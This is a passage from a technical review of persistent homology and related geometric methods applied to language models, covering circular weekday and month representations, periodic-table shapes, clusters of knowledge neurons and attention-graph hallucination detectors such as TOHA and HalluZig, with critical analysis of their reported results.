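A barcode does not depend on which prompt produced which point. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the same prompt about Germany with "Berlin". A second model is identical except that these two last-token activations are swapped at every layer. It gets both answers wrong, but its point clouds contain the same points, so all its barcodes are the same, including the zigzag barcode. The same argument works for any number of prompts, so a model that gets every capital wrong could have the same barcodes as one that gets every capital right.

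Unlabelled measurements can help locate changes, such as the layers where prompts' nearest neighbours stop changing or the training steps where the activation cloud moves fastest. They can also show that two models arrange the same prompts differently. But they can't show which facts a model has stored or whether those facts are correct.

One small example from Gardinazzi and colleagues comes closer to studying factual knowledge, because each point has a known meaning. They used twelve prompts to ask Mistral which month comes four months after a given one, and connected each prompt to its two nearest neighbours. At the token for the given month, one loop lasted from layer 5 to layer 14. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, another loop lasted from layer 21 to layer 32.

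A loop alone would not be surprising, because a graph of twelve points with at least two neighbours each always contains a cycle, although triangles may fill it. Survival over ten or more layers is better evidence of a stable arrangement, but the bar would be the same if the months lay around the ring in a scrambled order. Calendar order is only one of almost 20 million possible orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same, so finding the months in that order would tie the shape to something the model knows. Testing whether the model uses the ring to answer would still require changing the ring and checking whether the answer changes.

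## Experiments that alter how facts are represented

Researchers have altered rings and other shapes in models' internal representations to see whether the models' answers change too. They have mostly used the days of the week, the months and the periodic table, where the facts form a cycle. Other experiments suppress groups of neurons or reroute the computation behind a single fact. Many of these changes altered the models' answers, so the models were using the altered information. But few of the experiments involved persistent homology, and a changed answer does not prove that the change in shape caused it.

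### Weekdays and months on a circle

A circle suits the days of the week because adding two days is the same rotation from any starting day, so Saturday plus two days gives Monday without a special rule for the end of the week.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They started from the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, described in the previous section. In the simpler of their two clustering methods, they connected any two directions whose cosine similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a candidate concept. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted them using PCA. The days and the months each lay in order around a circle in both models, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

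The connected groups are the components of a threshold graph, which is H0 at a single scale. Engels and colleagues found the circles by inspecting the plots and applying two statistical tests, without using persistent homology. One test checks whether rotating the axes can make the two coordinates independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are. The other measures how many points share almost the same value along some axis. These tests can distinguish a circle from simpler arrangements, but they don't establish that there is a loop, because a curved arc could also pass them.

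Engels and colleagues then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to do calculations with days and months, such as finding the day two days after Monday. They report that moving an activation along the circle changed the answer predictably. The models therefore use the information in the plane of the circle, but they may not need the circular arrangement. Moving an activation from Monday's position to Thursday's replaces one day with another, which could change the answer however the seven positions were arranged.

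The effect also depends on the layer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports interventions on calculations with months, days and clock times. Changing activations based on the inputs had more effect in earlier layers, while changing them based on the answer had more effect in later ones. Changing only an activation's length did almost nothing. Changing only its angle, based on the inputs, also had little effect, so the early effect does not come from the angle alone.

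### Seven separate days

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, found the weekday circle in both Llama's activations and its outputs, and similar structures for months, letters and ages. If such a circle is continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time such as late Monday. Engels and colleagues had found some support for this. Early times of day shifted the activation towards the previous day, and late times shifted it towards the next.

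In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the idea and found seven separate states instead. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the weekday's layer 2 activation around this curve in equal steps. The layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence barely changed while the moved activation was near one of the days, but changed rapidly between days.

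Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a small push in any direction at layer 2 affected layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the areas of low sensitivity extended outwards from the centre like spokes. The seven weekday words in the vocabulary could explain part of this pattern, which weakened but did not disappear when they excluded those words from the model's predictions. Moving the activation at layer 28 instead changed the output more smoothly, but they expect layers that late to represent the model's next word more than the day itself.

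The spaces between the days on the ring did not represent the time of day either. Adding a clock time to a sentence rotated the weekday's activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", rotated it by similar amounts. Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation along the ring towards the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which hardly changed the predicted hour. An equally large change off the ring, based on the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. In almost 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the weekday activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

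Persistent homology could detect this difference if the cloud had enough points. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have an H1 bar from 0.87 to 1.95. If thousands more sentences landed near the same seven points, the bar would still begin at about 0.87, the distance between neighbouring days. If they filled the whole circle, it would begin near 0. Gardinazzi and colleagues found their loop of months with only one prompt per month, so it can't show whether the ring is continuous.

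### The periodic table

The periodic table has a more complicated structure, because atomic number rises steadily while chemical properties repeat. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) tested several shapes for the first 50 elements in Llama 3.1 70B. They chose the shapes in advance and did not use persistent homology.

Each shape gives every element coordinates calculated from its atomic number r, group (column) g, and period (row) p. An angle θ = 2πg/18 places the 18 groups around a circle. Lei and Cooper reduced the activations with PCA and fitted a linear map from the reduced activations to the coordinates. To test an element, they ran this map backwards from its coordinates to construct an artificial activation. They inserted it at layer 20, at the last token of "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", and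 recorded the number the model produced.

The table shows how often the answer was within 2 of the correct atomic number. It also gives R², which measures how closely the answers matched the correct numbers overall, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Shape | Coordinates | Within 2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | r | 38% | 0.89 |
| Grid | r, g, p | 48% | 0.81 |
| Spiral | cos θ, sin θ, r | 70% | 0.76 |
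| Widening spiral | r cos θ, r sin θ, r | 72% | 0.82 |
| Line with shuffled atomic numbers | shuffled r | 10% | 0.01 |
| Spiral with shuffled angles | cos and sin of shuffled θ, r | 20% | 0.64 |
| Widening spiral, with a prompt about plain numbers | r cos θ, r sin θ, r | 48% | −0.49 |

Random guesses from 1 to 50 would be within 2 of the right number about 10% of the time, so shuffling the atomic numbers removed all the useful information. Shuffling the angles also did much more harm than leaving them out. The activations evidently carry information about an element's group as well as its atomic number.

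The evidence for a spiral in particular is weaker. The line has the highest R², so the spirals score best only on the other measure. Lei and Cooper prefer that measure because the model's internal distances between numbers are unreliable for large differences. For example, its vector for 10 is closer to the one for 40 than to the one for 21. The widening spiral also scored 48% when the prompt was about plain numbers instead of elements, so part of its success probably comes from how the model represents numbers in general.

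The experiment does not require topology either. Each coordinate of a spiral is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so the method is equivalent to running three linear probes in reverse. A spiral is also an open curve, so its barcode has no long H1 bar unless successive turns are close enough to connect before the hole in the middle fills.

Lei and Cooper also used linear probes to test whether the model recalls facts that the prompt doesn't request. Up to the intermediate layers, probes predicted an element's group about as well from prompts about its atomic number as from prompts about its group. In the later layers, they did much worse on the atomic-number prompts. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the same activation can carry several facts before the model selects one.

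### Groups of neurons that store the same fact

Chen and colleagues come closest to using persistent homology in an experiment on recall. They studied how MLP neurons in GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B store facts such as which sports team a person plays for. They looked for "degenerate" sets of neuron groups, in which each group can produce the same fact on its own. Activating any one group should make the correct answer about as likely as activating all of them, and suppressing every group should make it much less likely. They chose "degenerate", a term from biology, over "redundant" because each group may also help store other facts.

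Their method, Neuronal Topology Clustering, has four steps:

1. Raise each neuron from a baseline to its actual value and add up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Keep the neurons with the largest effects.
2. Calculate the distances between these neurons from their connection weights, as described in the first section.
3. Raise a distance threshold from zero, and record where each cluster forms and where it merges with another neuron or cluster. The difference is the cluster's persistence. Keep clusters with more than half the highest persistence.
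4. Activate each remaining cluster, and keep it if the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.3.

Suppose neuron b is at distances 1, 2 and 5 from neurons a, c and d, and all other distances are longer. The cluster {a, b} forms at distance 1 and merges with c at distance 2, so its persistence is 1. The cluster {a, b, c} lasts from 2 to 5, so its persistence is 3. Leaving aside the final cluster of all four neurons, only {a, b, c} passes the third step.

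The method therefore uses persistence only in the third step, and defines it differently from an H0 barcode. In an H0 barcode, every component is born at zero, so the four neurons would have finite bars of length 1, 2 and 5. Chen and colleagues instead start a new lifetime whenever a cluster grows. Both sets of numbers come from the same minimum spanning tree. The third step is thus hierarchical clustering with a rule for choosing among the clusters, and it doesn't use loops.

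### Suppressing and enhancing the groups

To test the groups, Chen and colleagues set the neurons' values or connection weights to zero. As long as one group remained active, the probability of the correct answer fell by less than 20%. When they suppressed all the groups, the probability typically fell by 40–60%. An earlier version of the paper, *The Da Vinci Code of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), gives average drops of 9.3% and 55.6% for GPT-2. Its LLaMA2 results are unreliable because the table lists identical values for topological clustering and K-means at every set size shown.

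The newer version compares methods using a score for how sudden the final drop is:

score = (drop with all groups suppressed − average drop with some suppressed) / standard deviation of the drops with some suppressed

For example, partial drops of 10% and 14% followed by a full drop of 50% give (50 − 12)/2 = 19. The table shows the average scores.

| Clustering method | GPT-2 | LLaMA2 7B |
|---|---|---|
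| AMIG, an earlier method limited to pairs of neurons | 1.68 | 2.98 |
| DBSCAN | 6.43 | 4.87 |
| K-means | 6.68 | 6.18 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 8.71 | 10.50 |
| Neuronal Topology Clustering | 26.82 | 11.63 |

These averages combine two different measures. With only two groups there is no standard deviation to divide by, so the score is just the difference between the two drops. Without those cases, topological clustering still leads the next-best method by 23.2 to 10.5 in GPT-2 and by 11.4 to 5.3 in LLaMA2. But the score depends heavily on the standard deviation. If the partial drops in the example were 11.9% and 12.1%, the score would rise from 19 to 380, even though the average partial drop and the full drop would stay the same.

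It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from persistence. The fourth step selects groups for their ability to produce the answer, which is close to what the score measures. Chen and colleagues say they applied the general-purpose clustering algorithms directly to the distances, while their own method also considers function. A fairer comparison would apply the probability test to every method's clusters or to none.

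In a second set of experiments, Chen and colleagues tested recall from damaged questions, in which they had replaced, added or deleted a token. When they suppressed the degenerate neurons, the correct answer was about 30–50% less likely for a damaged question than for the original. The gap was smaller when they suppressed the same number of other knowledge neurons or random neurons.

They also doubled the neurons' values or weights for damaged questions that the models had answered wrongly. In the 2024 version, the models then answered 7% to 17% of these questions correctly, depending on the model and method. In the newer version, the improvement was about twice that from the other knowledge neurons. Because the test used only questions the models had answered wrongly, accuracy could only rise, and the test could not measure how many correct answers the same change would have made wrong.

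The groups may also be useful for teaching a model new facts. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA2 on invented updates to facts, then tested it on new and old facts. Training only the degenerate neurons gave 68.2% accuracy on the new facts and 62.9% on the old ones, while training the whole model gave 69.2% and 35.7%. Training only the other knowledge neurons gave 64.7% and 60.8%, so most of the protection for old facts came from restricting training to a small set of relevant neurons, whether or not they were degenerate.

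Together these experiments give fairly good evidence that the selected neurons affect recall. They don't show that the shape of the clusters matters, because Chen and colleagues did not change how long a cluster persists while keeping its neurons' total effect on the answer the same. They also acknowledge that their distance measure ignores whether a connection is positive or negative, and that other researchers dispute the idea that individual neurons store facts.

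### Facts as sums of vectors

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose instead that the vector for a subject already contains its attributes. The vector for France, for example, might be the sum of vectors for Paris, the French language and the euro. The MLP then selects the part that matches the relation in the question.

They tested this in one-layer transformers trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. They used linear maps to change the part of a subject's vector that corresponded to one attribute. The model gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept its answers for the others. They then froze the model, invented new facts and built new subject vectors to match. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts, so it had learned a general way of selecting attributes and not just a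 list of facts.

The account also explains many of the errors in models with too few dimensions to store every fact. In 78–84% of errors, the model gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, like answering "French" when asked for the capital of France. By chance, this would happen in 0.37% of cases.

If this account is right, the overall shape of the subjects' vectors may reveal little about which facts a model has stored. In the random-fact setting, no two subjects share an attribute for the same relation. In an idealised case where the attribute vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, any two subjects with R attributes each are √(2R) apart. All the finite H0 bars then have the same length and there are no H1 bars, whichever facts the model has learned. Real subjects share attributes, so their vectors could form clusters based on those attributes.

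The evidence from ordinary language models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an answer's first token from the subject's activation. On facts that three models knew, the probes ranked the correct token first 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. These results show that a linear probe can read the attributes, but not that the models select them in the way the theory describes.

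### Several routes to one fact

Even if a shape carries a fact at one layer, the model may be able to recall the fact without that shape. The rerouting experiments of Hochman and colleagues, described in the first section, give an idea of how common this is. They tested 2,000 prompts per model and first looked for the shortest routes, which skipped at least one layer for 33.1% of facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 78.6% in Qwen3 8B. A different route also worked for 80.1% and 82.7% of facts, respectively. For about a third of the facts, they could combine the beginning of one route with the end of another.

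The first route usually ended early, on average at layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen. The alternative ended at about layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. But the activation at the end of the first route was often not enough, because the correct answer also depended on information from earlier on the route. When Hochman and colleagues supplied that activation to all later layers and replaced the earlier activations with those of another subject, LLaMA failed to give the correct answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%.

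Null results are hard to interpret because a fact has no single location. If a researcher destroys a ring at layer 10 and the model still answers correctly, the ring may have been irrelevant, or another route may have compensated for its loss. Hochman and colleagues caution that they don't know whether models use the alternative routes when nobody interferes.

### Testing the topology itself

To show that topology matters to recall, researchers would have to change the topology without changing the information that the activations carry. For the days of the week, they could open the ring of seven activations into an arc, keeping the days distinct and in order. If the model relies on the loop, it should make more errors in sums that cross the break, such as Saturday plus two days, than in other sums. As a control, they could move the activations just as far but keep the loop, for example by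 stretching the circle into an ellipse. Without that control, errors might only mean that the later layers received activations unlike those in training.

None of these experiments on facts made that comparison. Engels and colleagues moved activations along a ring, and Lei and Cooper used linear maps to place them on shapes chosen in advance. Guérand and Nguyen used barcodes to choose how to change activations, but their experiments concerned refusals, not factual recall. Gupta and colleagues also cite findings that statistical regularities in data can produce such shapes, and that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculations.

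The best causal evidence for a topological method in factual recall therefore comes from Chen and colleagues, who studied connected clusters of neurons. Their results suggest that persistence can help find neurons worth suppressing, although hierarchical clustering with the same probability test might work as well. Experiments on loops in activations show that models use the positions of the points, but not that they use the hole in the middle.

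## Detecting hallucinations from attention graphs

A detector can use an attention graph to judge a single answer, because the graph's points are the tokens of one prompt and its response. TOHA, the detector by Bazarova and colleagues, measures how strongly a response connects to its prompt. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) introduces a detector of the same name that follows loops in the graph from layer to layer.

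Both detectors do well in the papers that introduced them, but their scores are closely related to much simpler statistics of the attention weights. In an independent test, TOHA's features were no better on average than a plain ratio of attention weights.

### Unsupported answers and false answers

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with known facts, and faithfulness errors, which depart from the text or instructions the model was given.

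Suppose a passage about a museum doesn't mention its location, and a model's summary adds that the museum is in Lyon. If it is in Lyon, the addition is true but unsupported. If the passage gives the wrong opening date and the summary repeats it, the date is faithful to the passage but false. Testing whether a model has recalled a fact from its weights requires labels based on truth.

| Dataset | What the text is | What the labels mainly test | Detector |
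|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, CoQA, MS MARCO, HotpotQA | Answers to questions about supplied passages | Support | TOHA |
| XSum | Summaries of supplied news articles | Support | TOHA |
| RAGTruth summaries (CNN/DM and Recent News) | Summaries of supplied news articles | Support | Both |
| FAVA | Passages written like Wikipedia abstracts | Facts | HalluZig |
| NQ-Open, TruthfulQA | Answers to questions without a passage | Recalled facts | HalluZig |

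All of TOHA's results in its own paper therefore concern support by a supplied text.

### How TOHA scores a response

TOHA starts with the graph of one attention head, where distances are 1 minus the attention weights. It sets all distances within the prompt to zero, so the prompt is a single component from the start. It then computes the H0 barcode, adds up the lengths of the bars, and divides the sum by the number of response tokens. Bazarova and colleagues call the sum a topological divergence.

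In this example, the prompt has the tokens A, B and C, and the response has the tokens X, Y and Z. Each row of the table gives one response token's attention weights.

| | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | | |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0, the prompt, X, Y and Z are four separate components. At 0.40, the edge between Z and Y appears and joins them. At 0.55, the edge between Y and C joins Y and Z to the prompt. At 0.60, the edge between X and Y joins X to the rest. The bars have lengths 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, so the divergence is 1.55, or about 0.52 per response token.

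By the spanning-tree identity, these bars correspond to the edges of a minimum spanning forest, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens. The divergence cannot exceed the number of response tokens. If no attention weight changes by more than ε, the score per token changes by at most ε.

Bazarova and colleagues set the distances between prompt tokens to zero, and detection is much worse without this step. When they used the spanning tree of the whole graph instead, AUROC on CoQA fell from 0.90 to 0.75 for Mistral 7B and from 0.89 to 0.60 for Llama 2 7B. A prompt is often much longer than its response, so the edges within the prompt can outweigh the edges that attach the response.

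### How much the forest adds

A simpler score comes close to this one and needs no topology. Each response token contributes 1 minus its largest attention weight to any earlier token, and the score is the sum of these contributions. In the example, X contributes 0.70, Y 0.55 and Z 0.40, for a total of 1.65.

The divergence is at most this total. If each response token keeps only its edge to the earlier token it attends to most, then following these edges back from any response token eventually leads to the prompt. The edges therefore form a forest that connects every response token to the prompt, and the minimum forest cannot be longer than this one.

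The two numbers differ when a later token's second-largest weight is greater than an earlier token's largest weight. Y's second-largest weight is 0.40, on X, while X's largest weight on an earlier token is 0.30. The minimum forest therefore attaches X through Y, which lowers the total by 0.10.

In some heads there is no difference. Suppose every response token puts at least half of its attention on one earlier token. Each token's weights add up to 1, so its other weights are at most half. The chosen edges are then the strongest available, so no other forest with the same number of edges can be shorter. Topology can add information only in heads that spread their attention more widely.

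Nobody seems to have measured how large the difference is in practice. The attention features that Bazarova and colleagues compare with TOHA do not include the average largest weight, so we can't tell from their results whether the forest is better than this simpler score.

They also interpret the divergence as a measure of how much new information the response contains. The divergence is at least as large as the increase in the spanning tree's length when the response is added to the prompt, and statisticians can estimate the entropy of a point cloud from the length of its spanning tree. But that estimate assumes points in an ordinary space of known dimension, and attention distances can violate the triangle inequality. The divergence also ignores which prompt token an edge leads to. If a head put all its attention on the first token of the prompt, the divergence would be zero regardless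 of the response's content.

### Heads that copy

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B each have 1,024 attention heads, and most are of little use for this task. TOHA selects heads using a small set of labelled responses, normally 100. For each head, it subtracts the average score of the supported responses from that of the hallucinated ones, then ranks the heads by this difference. It averages the scores of the top-ranked heads, using whichever number of heads from one to ten gives the highest AUROC on the labelled set. Bazarova and colleagues describe TOHA as training-free, although it uses labels to select heads. About 50 labelled responses are enough, and a single head already works well.

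The same four heads in Mistral and three in Llama 2 7B tended to rank highest, whichever of three datasets supplied the labels. Many of the selected heads were also among their model's 25 strongest copying heads. A copying head attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. If there is no earlier occurrence, it tends to attend to the first token of the prompt instead. This matches Bazarova and colleagues' observation that hallucinated responses often had strong edges to the first token in the attention graphs.

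The first token belongs to the prompt, so an edge to it shortens the forest just as an edge to any other prompt token does. Hallucinated responses can score higher only if their attention to the first token is weaker than supported responses' attention to the words they copy.

Bazarova and colleagues also tested the four strongest copying heads, chosen without any hallucination labels. For Llama 2 7B, these heads gave an AUROC of 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO, close to the 0.90 and 0.65 of TOHA's normal method. For Mistral, they gave 0.77 and 0.66, compared with 0.89 and 0.76. Copying therefore explains much of TOHA's success in Llama 2 7B, but less of it in Mistral.

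A detector that relies on copying should do best when a correct answer repeats words from the passage. It should have more trouble with good paraphrases and with answers copied from the wrong part of the passage.

### TOHA's results

The table compares TOHA with two standard baselines. Maximum entropy uses the model's most uncertain next-token prediction in the response. SelfCheckGPT generates more answers to the same prompt, here 20, and checks whether they agree with the first. Each cell gives the AUROC of TOHA, maximum entropy and SelfCheckGPT, in that order.

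| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM and Recent News | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.76; 0.68; 0.67 | 0.60; 0.60; 0.59 | 0.89; 0.73; 0.93 | 0.96; 0.75; 0.83 | 0.66; 0.71; 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65; 0.65; 0.60 | 0.56; 0.59; 0.60 | 0.90; 0.65; 0.77 | 0.87; 0.73; 0.78 | 0.68; 0.56; 0.67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67; 0.62; 0.61 | 0.56; 0.53; 0.60 | 0.92; 0.66; 0.88 | 0.88; 0.78; 0.75 | 0.66; 0.59; 0.61 |
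| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | not tested | 0.84; 0.82; 0.95 | 0.87; 0.60; 0.78 | 0.65; 0.65; 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | not tested | not tested | 0.79; 0.85; 0.75 | 0.77; 0.47; 0.77 | 0.69; 0.60; 0.72 |

TOHA beat maximum entropy in 15 of the 21 comparisons and lost in three. Against SelfCheckGPT, it won 13 and lost seven. Its best results were on CoQA and SQuAD, where answers are usually short and close to the wording of the passage. On summaries it scored at most 0.69. On HotpotQA, where a question draws on several documents, it scored 0.71 with Mistral and 0.80 with Llama 2 13B, against 0.70 for the best baseline in each case.

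Bazarova and colleagues report that TOHA's lead over every baseline is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0016 for SelfCheckGPT. That figure is consistent with results from the version of SelfCheckGPT that generates only one extra answer. Applying the same kind of test to the rounded results for 20 answers gives a p-value of about 0.13. The test also treats the 21 results as independent, although they come from only five datasets.

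The labels probably make hallucinations easier to detect in CoQA and SQuAD than in real use. An answer counted as supported if it matched the reference answer exactly. It counted as hallucinated if it had little overlap with the reference and contained no correct answer, and GPT-4o confirmed the error. These rules leave out most borderline answers. In SQuAD the reference answers are also extracts from the passage, so an exact match is likely to be a copy, which makes detection with copying heads easier.

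TOHA's clearest advantage is speed. On 16 MS MARCO examples with Mistral, it took about a seventh as long as SelfCheckGPT did when generating one extra answer. SelfCheckGPT usually generates 10 to 20, so Bazarova and colleagues estimate that TOHA is over 70 times faster in normal use. TOHA ran about as fast as the entropy baseline because it needs only the attention weights from a single run of the model and a spanning forest for at most ten heads.

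### Comparisons with probes and other attention features

TOHA also beat a linear probe trained on 100 labelled examples. On Llama 2 13B, the probe scored 0.65 on CoQA and 0.78 on SQuAD, compared with 0.92 and 0.88 for TOHA. TOHA's leads on the other three datasets were smaller, at 0.01 to 0.08. This is good evidence that TOHA needs few labels, but it doesn't show what a well-trained probe could do. The results of Srey and colleagues suggest that 100 examples may be too few.

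In a separate experiment, Bazarova and colleagues trained classifiers on the divergences of every head and compared them with classifiers trained on six other kinds of attention feature, including entropy, the share of near-zero weights, attention to the first token, and ordinary barcode statistics.

| Model and dataset | Divergence | Best other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, MS MARCO | 0.86 | 0.77 |
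| Mistral 7B, CoQA | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B, MS MARCO | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 7B, CoQA | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The divergence separates the prompt from the response, which most of the other features do not, and this gives it an advantage unrelated to topology. The lookback ratio, from an earlier detector called Lookback Lens, also makes this separation, so it is a fairer comparison. For each response token, the ratio is the average attention weight on response tokens divided by the sum of that average and the average weight on prompt tokens. With heads chosen by TOHA's method, the lookback ratio scored 0.76 on CoQA and 0.59 on XSum for Llama 2 7B, while TOHA scored 0.90 and 0.68.

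### An independent test

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested TOHA's divergence under different conditions. They used seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics, and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained the same kind of logistic regression on all heads.

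One of the competing methods was LapEigvals, a spectral approach that Binkowski had helped to develop. It treats attention as a graph and calculates the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. These eigenvalues generally describe how well connected a graph is. Here the Laplacian is triangular, like the table of attention weights, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each one is the average attention a token receives from later positions, minus the attention it gives itself.

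An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention although it means little, such as punctuation or the marker at the start of the text. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives. Binkowski and colleagues built a detector, SinkProbe, from the highest sink scores in each head. They argue that TOHA also depends on sinks, because a token with high attention has short edges and is likely to appear in the forest.

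Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the divergence beat the lookback ratio 15 times and lost 12 times, and the average difference was less than 0.001. The divergence beat LapEigvals 20 times, by 0.007 on average. SinkProbe beat the divergence in 25 cases, by about 0.01 on average. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between test folds.

This result does not refute the TOHA paper, because the conditions differ. Binkowski and colleagues had hundreds or thousands of labels per dataset, whereas TOHA's main advantage is that it needs few. Most of their tasks also have no supporting passage. It is unclear whether the models saw one for SQuADv2, since their paper calls the dataset reading comprehension but lists a version labelled "nocontext". But the test suggests that the large advantage over lookback ratios does not extend to other conditions.

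It also reports results on recalled facts, where the divergence scored 0.75–0.82 on NQ-Open, 0.83–0.87 on TriviaQA, and 0.76–0.81 on TruthfulQA. These questions come without a text that could support the answer, so TOHA's rationale does not explain the scores. The divergence may reflect how uncertain the model is, or which kinds of question it usually gets wrong. The second explanation remains possible because the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

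*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) predicts correctness from a still simpler attention statistic, which measures how far each token's attention is from being spread evenly. Incorrect answers tended to have more concentrated attention, especially among the most extreme tokens. This need not contradict TOHA, where a weaker largest weight raises the score. TOHA uses only a few heads, chosen because hallucinations weaken their attention, and other heads may concentrate on sinks when an answer is wrong.

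### The same divergence applied to code

*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the divergence to programs written by language models. Its labels are more objective than those in the TOHA paper, because a program counts as a hallucination if it fails its functional tests. The two papers share an author, so *CodeTD* is not an independent replication.

For each attention head, the detector calculates the divergence in both directions between prompt and response, a version of the divergence based on H1 loops, and the average attention from tokens to themselves. It passes these values to a classifier made of many decision trees. All solutions to the same programming problem are kept together in either the training set or the test set.

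On code written by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, CodeTD reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the HumanEval benchmark, 0.81 on MBPP and 0.69 on BigCodeBench. LapEigvals scored 0.82, 0.78 and 0.65. Generating several solutions to each HumanEval problem and keeping the one with the best CodeTD score raised the share of correct programs from 39% to 57%.

Performance fell when the training and test benchmarks differed. When trained on MBPP, CodeTD scored 0.72 on DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval solutions. The average log probability that the model gave its own tokens, a baseline that needs no training, scored nearly as high, at 0.69. For two of the five models, this baseline did better than CodeTD when CodeTD was trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval.

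It is also unclear how much of the success comes from topology. Adding the topological features to self-attention improved results in 92% of cases. However, when Voronkova and colleagues listed 15 of the best single features, ten were simply averages of self-attention.

### How HalluZig follows attention through the layers

HalluZig builds one graph per layer, always on the same tokens, without distinguishing the prompt from the response. It averages the attention weights of all the heads in the layer and keeps the largest 10% as edges. Between the graphs of every two consecutive layers, it inserts their union, which contains every edge in either graph. It then uses zigzag persistence to track loops through this sequence.

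Samaga and colleagues expect true statements to produce stable loops and hallucinations to produce many short-lived ones. However, they discard bars shorter than five layers as noise, which removes many of these short-lived loops. They summarise the remaining bars as a persistence image, a Betti curve or persistent entropy. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the text.

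The graphs contain no filled triangles, unlike those of Gardinazzi and colleagues, so the barcode is much simpler than it looks. Loops are never filled in, so a loop lasts through a run of layers only if all its edges do. To count the bars that cover layers 10 to 15, we can keep only the edges present in all six layers and use the usual formula, edges minus points plus components. If 900 edges remain and connect 200 tokens into one component, there are 900 − 200 + 1 = 701 such bars.

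The number of strong connections that last throughout each run of layers and the number of components they form therefore determine the entire H1 barcode. A classifier could use these counts directly without computing zigzag persistence.

The counts also depend heavily on text length. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs of tokens, and 10% of these is 495 edges, which form at least 396 loops. With 200 tokens, there are 1,990 edges and at least 1,791 loops. Longer passages are also more likely to contain an error, and the passage-level labels mark the whole text as hallucinated if any part of it is. Samaga and colleagues do not report how well length alone would predict these labels, so some of HalluZig's accuracy could come from length.

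HalluZig names the computation its method requires as the main limitation but gives no running times. It uses general software for zigzag persistence, although it notes that the near-linear algorithm for graphs would also apply.

### HalluZig's results

The paper's main tables give the best of several runs with different random seeds, and an appendix gives the averages of five runs. The table below shows both for persistence images, which were usually the best summary. The baseline for FAVA and RAGTruth is the attention score, which averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself. The baseline for the other two datasets is LapEigvals.

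| Dataset | Model | Best run | Average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama 2 7B | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.723 |
| FAVA | Llama 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.789 | 0.682 |
| FAVA | Vicuna 7B | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.717 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Llama 2 7B | 0.734 | not given | 0.542 |
| NQ-Open | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| NQ-Open | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
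| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.539 |

Using averages lowers the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07. On NQ-Open, HalluZig then does worse than LapEigvals with both models. On FAVA it still leads by 0.06 to 0.11, but it has the advantage of training on 80% of the labelled passages, while the attention score needs no training.

The other two summaries of the barcode did worse. On RAGTruth, persistent entropy scored 0.51 to 0.53, which is close to guessing and below the attention score. On FAVA with Llama 2 7B, persistent entropy averaged 0.70 and Betti curves averaged 0.72, both also below the attention score.

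The result on RAGTruth is more encouraging. TOHA, which had far fewer labels, scored only 0.56 on summaries from the same collection with the same model.

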